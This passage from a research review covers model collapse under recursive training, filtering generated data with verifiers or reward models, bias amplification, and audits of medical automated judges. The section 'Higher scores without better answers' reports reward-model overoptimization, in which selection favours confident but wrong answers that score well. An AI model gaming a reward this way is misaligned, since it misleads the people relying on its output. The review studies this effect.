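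Clinical quality also doesn't fit the simple definitions used in the proofs. Amin and colleagues assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the check is never wrong. These assumptions suit answers that a program can check, but two experienced doctors may disagree about whether an omission from a discharge summary matters. Yi and colleagues assume a single true set of parameters but acknowledge that natural language may not have a single true model. Without one, there is no agreed reference point for measuring a verifier's bias.

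The threshold from Feng and colleagues applies only if the verifier judges each sample independently. Best-of-N selection violates this condition because keeping one candidate means rejecting the rest. Their simplified formula also uses the same two acceptance rates for every case. But an automated judge trained on much the same text as the generator is likely to share its misconceptions, and would then accept wrong answers most often in the cases where the generator produces them.

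The results on mixing real and generated data assume that the real data is clean and fixed. Once doctors draft their notes with a language model, some of the text a developer counts as real is generated, so the true share of real data is lower than the recorded share. Medical practice also changes. If a guideline replaces a treatment after the raters have finished, the reward model continues to favour the old one. Each round of filtering then pulls the model being trained back toward the old treatment, while new patient records pull it toward current practice.

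## Language-model experiments with and without filtering

Experimental results for real language models are more mixed than those from the equations. Small models get worse when each round's unfiltered output replaces the original data, but they degrade much less, or not at all, when the original data stays in the training set. Filtering clearly helped in some studies and made no significant difference in others. In one small test, it made a model more overconfident.

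### Retraining without a filter

In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The model then generated the next 64 tokens for each 64-token passage, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset without checking its quality, and that model generated another.

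When no original text remained after the first round, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, still far below OPT-125m's perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning. In a second setting, a random 10% of the original data stayed in every round, and performance declined only slightly. Those models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the retained data may not fully explain the smaller decline.

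Two changes in the generated text explain the average. A growing part of the text was passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, while another part was errors that the first model would never have produced. A prompt about medieval church towers first led to more text about churches, but by the fifth round the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

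Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this design discards the old data in every round, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and each model then generated a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model either on the newest stories alone (replacement) or on all the stories so far, including the original ones (accumulation). The table gives the loss on held-out stories, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so losses of 1.82 and 2.91 correspond to perplexities of 6.2 and 18.4.

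| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

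Replacement raised the loss of every model, and accumulation slightly lowered it. But accumulation also gave the later models more text to learn from. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran replacement with a dataset that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by round 4, so extra data alone did not prevent the increase.

The same effect can be calculated exactly for linear regression. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its first-round value if new data replace the old, 2.9 times if new data replace the old but the dataset grows each round, and 1.55 times if data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value, however many rounds follow.

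The experiments don't show that accumulation is safe in general, because the largest language model had 125 million parameters and only the replacement runs lasted ten rounds. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original data, TinyStories, so it contained no human text. Limiting the error also doesn't make the generated data useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation led to a worse final model than training on real data alone.

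Rare details can also disappear under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces. After several rounds of accumulation, its new faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so a test that used such photographs would not have detected that glasses had disappeared from the newly generated faces.

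None of these experiments used a filter, and accumulating data offers less protection when a filter consistently favors certain outputs. If every round adds a batch as large as the original dataset, the original data makes up only a tenth of the total by round ten. A presentation found in 5% of the original records is then guaranteed to make up at least 0.5% of the training data, but no more, by the same reasoning as the minimum for mixed data in the previous section.

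### Selection hidden in the sampling settings

"Unfiltered" data has often already gone through a kind of selection during generation. A low temperature makes the model choose probable tokens even more often than its own probabilities imply, so its output contains less rare material before any filter is applied. In the table, ten rounds of replacement at temperature 0.3 raised the perplexity to about 19,000. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and has a similar bias toward probable text.

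A model that trains on exact samples from its own distribution should, on average, not change at all. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the short proof. If p(y) is the probability of output y, and ∇ gives the direction in which the model's parameters must move to increase a quantity, then the average update is

E[∇ ln p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

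Training on a sample makes the model more likely to produce that output again. Rare outputs are sampled less often than common ones, but each changes the model more, so the changes cancel on average. Some random variation remains because any real set of samples is finite.

Sumit and colleagues then investigated why models become narrower anyway. The language model Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell by 60% between the first and the fifth set of answers. Most of the decline came from training on every answer twice. The rest came from the sampler, which excluded the least likely tokens at each step and always chose the top token if its probability was at least 95%. The top token reached that threshold at 73% of steps in the original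 model and at 90% after five rounds. Entropy stayed flat when the model trained on each answer only once and the sampler excluded no tokens, although this result comes from a single run.

The standard loop barely changed overall accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Accuracy fell more, from 86.7% to 80.0%, on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, so a user who relied only on those answers would have seen about 50% more errors.

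Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, tried to prevent this kind of feedback by changing the training instead of the data. Their method, which they later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, ignores every token that the model already gives a probability above 90%, so training concentrates on the less predictable parts of the text. They tested it over six rounds on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. In each round, the model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a new batch of human text, so the share of real data fell from 100% to about 17%.

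Their main result is that models lasted 2.3 times as long before collapse, though the paper's conclusion gives a figure of 1.7. They count a model as collapsed when it scores below 75% on a test of facts from its first batch of training text, where guessing would give 50%. Other abilities declined as fast as with ordinary training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text lost 12.8 percentage points with ordinary training and 13.4 with the new method. The new method still finished ahead, at 48.4% against 45.7%, but its lead had been slightly larger in the first round.

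### Filtered and unfiltered data compared

Filtered self-training began as a way to improve models, before most of the research on collapse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise its origins in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model repeatedly writes out its reasoning for each question and trains on the reasoning that led to a correct answer. ReST, from Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues in 2023, uses a reward model to select outputs, which extends the method to tasks without an answer key. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects outputs in the same way, often for just one round. Later "self-rewarding" models judge their own output instead of relying on a separate verifier.

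These methods can improve on the starting model, but measuring the filter's contribution requires a comparison with an equal amount of unfiltered data, such as the random-selection control that Lambert proposes.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, programming and science, including comparisons with and without answer filtering. For each way of preparing the data, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote most of the answers. The answer filters included checks by another language model and agreement among several answers to the same question. None of them improved results significantly compared with no filtering.

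One likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1 made too few harmful mistakes for a filter to matter. An answer with a wrong final line can also contain many useful steps. The experiment provides little evidence about repeated self-training because the data came from a stronger model and the student trained on it only once.

Choosing questions mattered more than choosing answers. Guha and colleagues got better results when they selected questions by a language model's rating of their difficulty, or by the length of its response, than with the text-similarity and classifier filters common in pretraining. But in *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on models that reason about images and text, filtering examples by difficulty and removing very short ones both lowered performance, and the developers kept all 583,000 examples. They attribute the decline to less variety in the answers, but the smaller size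 of the filtered datasets could also explain some of it.

*MindLoom* (2026) reports the opposite result for a pipeline that composes difficult reasoning problems and filters sampled solutions before adding them to the training set. For Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, removing the filter hurt performance more than removing any other component. Leaving out a filter normally makes a dataset larger, so too few examples is unlikely to be the cause. New problems made by combining reasoning patterns may contain more faults than questions from established sources, which would give a filter more to remove.

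These results apply only indirectly to reward models trained on human ratings, because the filters compared mostly relied on automated judging, agreement between answers, or simple properties such as length. Unlike a vote among answers, a reward model can introduce its raters' preferences, and it can also reject a fluent but careless answer that the vote would accept.

### Hard prompts disappear first

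A filter that keeps only correct answers changes the mix of prompts in the training data as well as the quality of the answers. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of answering them correctly on each attempt, while the other half are hard, and it has a 5% chance. The model attempts each prompt four times, and the filter keeps every correct answer. An easy prompt supplies 3.6 training examples on average and a hard one supplies 0.2, so hard prompts make up about 5% of the training data instead of 50%.

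Keeping at most one answer per prompt raises the hard prompts' share to 16%. Making thirty attempts per prompt, with the same limit, raises it to 44%. Without either change, the next model trains mostly on tasks the previous one could already do, and the imbalance can grow from round to round. Best-of-N selection avoids this imbalance, but the model then trains on wrong answers to some of the hard prompts.

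Luo and colleagues found signs of such an imbalance in individual skills. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated generated data, then gave it and the original model school mathematics problems. They used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how well each model had mastered particular skills. The fine-tuned model was better at problems about data and money, which were already among the original's strengths, and worse at algebra and scheduling, which were already weaknesses. They call this a "polarization of competence". The estimates are rough because a language model decided which skills each problem required and no expert checked its labels.

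The imbalance can begin before any filter runs. Luo and colleagues explain that a model writing its own prompts tends to produce the kinds of problems it already solves. *MindLoom* counters a similar tendency with a bonus for less common reasoning patterns. Without the bonus, its smaller model did worse on most benchmarks.

A filter that compares generated samples with real ones can also reduce diversity. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that cannot pool their data, such as groups of healthcare providers. If each organisation selects generated samples by their similarity to its own records, the filter removes cases that are rare or absent there but matter elsewhere. They proved that such selection speeds up collapse, and in their experiments using a shared reference reduced the loss of diversity.

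### Higher scores without better answers

The more candidates best-of-N selection chooses from, the more likely that one of them has a flaw that raises its reward-model score.

A simple calculation shows how quality can rise and then fall. Suppose 99% of candidates receive a score equal to their true quality, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% sound confident but are wrong, and the reward model scores them above all the others even though their true quality is −2.

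| Candidates per prompt | Chance of selecting a flawed answer | Average true quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |

The selected answer's score keeps rising as candidates are added, but its true quality peaks at around ten candidates in this example. At 100 candidates, the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random. Where the peak falls depends on how common the flaw is and how badly the reward model mis-scores it. As with a biased verifier, the scores alone are not enough to locate the peak.

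Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment that used two reward models to measure the same kind of divergence during reinforcement learning. The second reward model is only a stand-in for true quality, since it was trained on the same kind of human preferences and may share some of the first model's errors.

Sumit and colleagues tested a filter that used the model's own confidence as the score. Before training, they adjusted the confidence scale so that average confidence matched accuracy. They then compared keeping the more confident half of each round's answers with keeping a random half, using the same number of training steps. After five rounds, the two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on confident answers overestimated its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. The confidence of the model trained on random answers matched its accuracy almost exactly.

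Sumit and colleagues ran the confidence filter only once and call the result a warning. The result also does not rule out the theory in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In that theory, a fixed base model scores several candidates for each prompt, whereas in Sumit and colleagues' experiment the changing model generated one answer per prompt and selected which of its answers to keep. A filter could also prevent collapse without keeping confidence accurate, or the reverse.

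### Conditions for a gain

Luo and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on repeated improvement. In their main experiment, they tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The human-written examples stayed in the training set throughout, and every round added 500 generated problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked the answers before training. Each round restarted training from the original model instead of the previous round's model, so damage to the parameters could not build up across rounds.

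Even under these favourable conditions, adding ordinary generated problems did not help. After five rounds, datasets built with two simple generation methods gave average scores 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower than the human examples alone. These datasets contained 2,500 more problems with checked answers, so correct answers alone did not make the extra data useful.

Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, ended 0.7 to 1.0 points above the human examples. It first identifies the current model's weak skills and prompts for problems that exercise them. The model then answers each of 2,000 candidate problems ten times. KITE leaves out the problems on which nearly all the answers agree, because they are probably too easy, and those on which the answers disagree most, because they may be too hard for the model. It selects 500 of the rest for training.

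Removing the search for weak skills lowered Llama-3-8B's average score from 45.2% with the full method to 43.2%, slightly below its score before any fine-tuning. Shifting the selection toward easier or harder problems lowered the score by only about half a point, a difference small enough to treat with caution. Luo and colleagues did not measure the individual skills again after using KITE, so the higher average doesn't establish that the weak skills recovered.

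In a longer run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, scores rose for nine rounds, by less each round. This is compatible with the prediction that a slightly biased verifier helps at first and later stops helping, but nine rounds are too few to tell whether scores would then decline.

Most of the successful examples used outside information. STaR had an answer key, Luo and colleagues used a more capable model as a checker, and the filter in the news-summary test by Yi and colleagues had access to human summaries. Guha and colleagues used a strong teacher model to write the answers, and further checking added little. The confidence filter had no outside information and did not improve accuracy. A reward model for clinical text falls between these cases because it contains information from its raters but has no answer key for the new text it scores.

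## Experiments on social bias in models trained on generated data

A model's average accuracy can stay level while its errors shift toward one group of people, so researchers who study bias have to score the model separately for each group. Repeated training on unfiltered output widened the differences between groups in some experiments, while generated medical images narrowed them in others. The effect seems to depend on who sets the mix of groups in the generated data and on whether the generator can portray each group accurately.

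### Men and women in generated biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, by Irina Proskurina, Antoine Gourru and Julien Velcin, reports the most direct test on a language model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection that records each person's profession and gender. The biographies were spread evenly over 28 professions, but the genders within professions were not balanced. In the test data, women make up about 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons.

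Proskurina and colleagues first trained the model on these human texts. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote a new set of biographies to replace the previous one, and the researchers trained it on the new set. They never filtered the generated biographies.

The experiments compared two ways of generating biographies and two ways of training on them. In seeded generation, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so it wrote about 52% of each text on average. In few-shot generation, the model saw three human-written biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. Recursive training continued from the previous round's model, while iterative training restarted from the same earlier model each round, so only the data carried over.

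To measure bias, they gave each model 19,600 human biographies that it had not trained on. For each one, the model chose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is

gap = % of men's biographies labelled correctly − % of women's biographies labelled correctly

If a model recognises 90% of male attorneys and 70% of female attorneys, the gap is +20 points. The overall gap is the root mean square of the 28 results, which is the square root of the average of their squares. Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of +30 and −10 combine to 22.4.

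| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, recursive | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded, iterative | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | not run |

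The last row is the control, in which the model kept training on the original human biographies. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13, while the gap for every version with generated text rose above 18 at some point. This is good evidence that the generated text, and not just the extra training, widened the gap.

In the seeded recursive version, some of the largest changes followed familiar stereotypes. The gap for nurses went from −8.75 to −42.75 because the model increasingly misclassified male nurses as physicians. The gap for attorneys went from 20.50 to 48.95 because it misclassified more female attorneys as paralegals. Other professions fit this pattern less well. The gap for interior designers grew from −30 to −49 by round four and then shrank to −21, and the gap for pastors, which was the largest at the start, barely changed.

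Some of this movement is probably noise. In the seeded iterative version, the gap for nurses over the five rounds was −27, −15, −8, −49 and −12, even though each round started from the same model. The test data include few male nurses, so a small change in the model can change their score a lot. The paper gives no error bars, and differences of a point or two in the overall gap may mean little.

### Whether bias grows before quality falls

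Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows well before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they propose the gap as an early warning. They base this conclusion partly on perplexity, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded recursive version while the gap widened. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, about half of which the previous model had written. A lower value means this text had become easier to predict, which also happens when a model's output becomes repetitive. Perplexity also fell to 12.01 in the human-only control, because the model kept seeing the same biographies.

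Their other measure of quality is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. It fell from 42.14% to 32.08% in the seeded recursive version. The first round fits their claim, since the gap rose by 2.7 points and MMLU hardly changed. But MMLU had dropped to 39.54% by round two and 35.54% by round three. By then, about two thirds of the total loss on MMLU had occurred, but less than half of the total rise in the gap.

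Most of the MMLU loss in this version also came from training a small model only on biographies, and had little to do with whether the text was generated. After four further rounds on human biographies alone, the control scored 34.57%, against 33.82% for the seeded recursive model at the same stage.

The iterative versions support the claim better. After four rounds of few-shot generation, the model's MMLU score had fallen by less than three points, and it identified professions more accurately than at the start (83.36% against 80.05%). But the gap had grown from 13.18 to 19.66. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

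A shrinking gap can be just as misleading. In the few-shot recursive version, the gap peaked in round two and then fell back almost to its starting value. By then, accuracy on professions had fallen to 71.66% and the MMLU score to chance level. A model that guesses is wrong about equally often for men and women, so its gap is close to zero. The gap therefore needs to be read together with accuracy in each group.

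The other bias measures also gave conflicting results. The score on SoFA, a test of how strongly a model links stereotypes to gender, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 in the seeded recursive version, but the control has no SoFA results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one. That share fluctuated between 55% and 62% and ended slightly below its starting value. A third measure, the difference in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies, changed almost as much in the human-only control as with generated text.

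### Groups that disappear, and quotas to keep them

In image models, a group can disappear from the generated data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on the previous generator's output, and trained a classifier on each generator's images. They used two datasets of digits, in which colour stood in for a social group, and two of faces. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group's share of the generated faces fell to 0% within ten rounds. A classifier assigned the group labels and may have been unreliable on badly degraded images.

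Collapse did not always increase the majority group's share. One set of generated digits converged on a shape like an 8, but both colour groups remained in similar numbers. On FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, the images deteriorated badly while the generated groups stayed in proportion. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate.

A separate set of experiments kept the same images and took only the labels from the previous classifier. Over 40 rounds on the digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% and the differences between groups grew. However, each classifier appeared close to 100% accurate and seemed to treat the groups almost equally when it was compared with its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. A hospital that checked a new model against notes drafted by the old one could be misled in the same way.

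Their proposed correction, STAR, also selects data, but by quota instead of reward score. For each training batch, STAR draws a pool that is usually 25% larger than needed. It tries to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label, then fills any remaining places at random. Suppose a batch needs 100 images and one combination makes up 4% of the generator's output. A pool of 125 contains about five such images, and STAR keeps all of them, which raises their share from 4% to 5%. If each new generator reproduced the share in its training data exactly, the share would reach about 12% after five rounds.

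STAR generally reduced unfairness when only the labels came from earlier models, but it was less reliable when the images did too. Applying it to the generators preserved more of the minority groups, but on one digit dataset the more balanced data produced a less fair classifier. On FairFace, STAR left large differences between races because the generators produced too few usable faces from the smaller groups, and no selection rule can add missing samples.

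Wyllie and colleagues also tried an even mix of real and generated data, which slowed the drift considerably. STAR's quotas then made a smaller difference because there was less drift to correct.

### Gaps that narrowed, by accident and by design

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) examined a single round of training. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace between 20% and 100% of them with images made from the same captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each resulting dataset and measured how well it found pictures of people from different groups.

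As the share of generated images rose, the difference between age groups widened, the difference between men and women narrowed, and the difference between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the results showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models and tested for leakage, meaning whether a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the caption alone. Captions from both models leaked more than human captions did. The gap rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model and was 2.2 at both the start and the end for the other.

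One explanation is that the captions determined much of the content, and that the web pictures were already about as skewed as the generator's output. Another is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in group scenes. A model cannot learn much about gender from a blurred face, so the gender gap may have narrowed because the images were poor, an effect that better generators would remove.

Medical researchers have deliberately used generated data to narrow performance gaps between patient groups. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) enlarged the training data for three diagnostic tasks with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They tested the classifiers on patients similar to those in the training data and on patients from other hospitals or countries, and averaged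 each result over five training runs.

In the skin-disease experiment, the real images came from patients in Hawaii and California, and the researchers removed images of men until at most 100 remained. They told the generator which diagnosis and sex to depict, asked for equal numbers of men and women, and kept the original frequency of each disease. The final training data was 75% generated and 25% real. Sensitivity, the share of true cases a classifier detects, rose for three skin cancers by 27.3% relative to the baseline on similar patients and by 63.5% on Australian patients. In the Australian test, the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller.

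Repeating the real images of the smaller group narrowed the gap only slightly, so the generated images did more than balance the groups. Part of this added benefit may have come from the unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia that the generator had also trained on. Men were also overrepresented in the Australian test, so a gain for men had a large effect on the overall figure.

When generating chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues specified only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race. The best classifier was trained entirely on generated X-rays, from a generator trained on 201,055 real ones. On X-rays from a different institution, its sex gap was 44.6% smaller than the baseline's, and its average area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 5.2% higher. On patients like those in the training data, its race gap was 31.7% smaller.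 These improvements cannot have come from adding images of a chosen group. In the third task, finding breast cancer in lymph-node tissue, half the training images were generated. Accuracy at an unseen hospital was 48.5% higher than without any augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than that of a classifier trained on real images with randomly altered colours.

Ktena and colleagues did not filter their generated images. Three dermatologists judged only half of the generated skin images they saw good enough to diagnose, but on those images they named the intended disease about as often as doctors do on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generated images helped because they were typical. Clinicians had confidently identified only five of more than 15,000 real training images as melanoma, while the generator could produce many clear examples. Typical images are useful in one round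 of training alongside real data, but the study did not test repeated training, where a preference for typical cases can compound.

Ktena and colleagues do not consider generated data a replacement for collecting more real data. They warn that a poor or biased generator could worsen inequalities. For instance, if it produced wrong images of a disease in one group, a classifier trained on those images could make confident mistakes for that group.

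### What separates amplification from correction

In the skin-disease experiment, the researchers chose how many images of each sex to generate, whereas in the chains of generators, each model's output determined the next mixture. The medical generators had also learned from real images and produced data only once.

*Data Feedback Loops* found that bias amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a model that samples faithfully describes about 80% of nurses as women, while a model that always chooses the more probable option describes every nurse as a woman.

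Correct group proportions are not enough to prevent bias. In seeded generation, the human-written opening of a biography often reveals the person's gender, so the share of women in each profession probably changed little from round to round. The equal-opportunity gap grew anyway, presumably because the generated continuations described men and women differently. The failures on FairFace suggest the same conclusion. Developers can request equal numbers of examples for each group, but the generator must be able to produce accurate ones.

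Filtering with a reward model can change the mix of groups in the data again after generation. Suppose a developer generates equal numbers of reports about men and women, and the reward model scores the women's reports 0.3 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the developer keeps the top quarter of all reports, women's share falls from 50% to about 41%. If the developer keeps only the top tenth, it falls to 37%. Ranking the reports within each group restores the equal shares, but women's reports that mention an atypical symptom can still be filtered out if the reward model scores them too low.

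Filters that don't use scores can also have this effect. Chen and colleagues point out that the creators of the web dataset they used had removed anything that appeared fewer than 100 times, which may have excluded content about minority groups before any generated images were added.

A limited search found no experiment that filters generated data with a reward model and then measures the effect on demographic groups, although one may exist. In a related experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, a confidence reward skewed the mix of classes, but the classes were objects and animals. The closest medical study, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), introduced RoentGen-v2, which generates chest X-rays from prompts specifying findings and patient demographics. The generated X-rays went through quality control. Training a classifier on them and then on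 real X-rays improved accuracy and fairness between groups across five international datasets. The study compared this order with training on real images alone, generated images alone, and a mixture. These comparisons show the value of the generated X-rays and the training order, but they do not isolate the effect of quality control on any patient group.

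## Audits of medical reward models and automated judges

To audit a reward model or automated judge, researchers give it texts that doctors have already rated, or pairs of texts that differ in one known way, and examine its scores or choices. An audit can show which errors a filter makes, but not how much those errors harm a model trained on the filtered data. In the published audits, automated judges agreed with doctors only moderately well, partly because doctors often disagree with each other. Trained reward models' scores also varied with the length, tone and dialect of the text.

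### Judges compared with doctors

The main medical test of this kind is *Med-RewardBench*, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built from medical images and questions in five public datasets. They kept questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and a panel of medical professionals removed or rewrote the unclear ones. This left 1,026 cases covering 13 organs or body regions and eight hospital departments. Twelve larger models answered the questions, and the researchers randomly picked two answers per case. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

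Ding and colleagues asked 32 models to make the same choices. The table shows how often some of them matched the doctors. Guessing would match them about 50% of the time.

| Model | Type | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | proprietary | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | open, general | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | proprietary | 60.3% |
| MedDr | medical | 57.8% |
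| HuatuoGPT-Vision | medical | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med | medical | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 52.1% |
| Med-Flamingo | medical | 51.3% |

With 1,026 cases, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so Med-Flamingo did no better than guessing and the other medical models did only slightly better. Training on medical images evidently did not teach them to compare two answers. GPT-4o's overall figure may be a mistake, because its scores for the 13 body regions average about 56%.

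Comparisons between specialties are much less certain. o1 matched the doctors in 76% of gastroenterology cases and 59% of ear, nose and throat cases, but a group of 80 cases has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Ding and colleagues don't report how often one doctor would have matched the others, so it is unclear how far 69% is below human performance. They cite as evidence of reliability that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer they checked, but at least two must agree when three people choose between two options. The doctors were also generalists, although some cases called for an ophthalmologist or a pathologist.

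The models in the table were automated judges, not reward models trained on doctors' ratings, despite the benchmark's name. They date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger models have since replaced most of them. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, which raised its agreement from 52.2% to 57.5%. Its training answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, a better judge, rather than from doctors.

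### How often doctors agree with each other

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides the human comparison that *Med-RewardBench* lacks. It grades answers to medical questions by whether they meet each of a set of written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians had graded the same answer on the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

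Simple accuracy is a poor way to compare graders on this data. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Researchers therefore use macro F1, which gives the two labels equal weight. For each label,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct uses of the label, FP the incorrect uses and FN the cases where the grader should have used it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the two results. The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is only about 0.44.

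OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got almost the same result, 0.707, when it repeated the test on 3,000 graded answers. Physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the question's theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that physicians agreed with each other slightly more than automated graders agreed with them. On 52 cases from the original test, physicians scored 0.728 against each other, while the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians. On the Japanese material, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items.

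A grader that matches the average physician can still be an unsafe filter. As Lambert argues, an automated judge repeats its errors while human errors vary, so two graders with the same F1 can damage a dataset to different degrees. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes judges that confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones when grading diagnostic codes. It also warns that judges share blind spots with generators from the same model family.

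The way researchers validate a grader can hide such errors. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with three senior physicians and accepts it if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if the 95% confidence interval for that F1 includes their average. A smaller test widens this interval, making it easier for a grader with a mediocre score to pass. The test used 159 items, three for each of 53 diseases, which is too few to detect a failure on any one disease.

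Developers who collect ratings for a reward model could reduce some of the disagreement among physicians by first filling in details missing from the questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information. When the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. However, unclear or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

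A reward model's scores also depend on who rated its training data. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians re-labelled 7,034 medical comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes for the better of two answers. The physicians agreed with the public vote in only 60% to 64% of cases. A reward model trained on public votes would often give higher scores to answers that physicians consider worse.

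### What raises a score besides correctness

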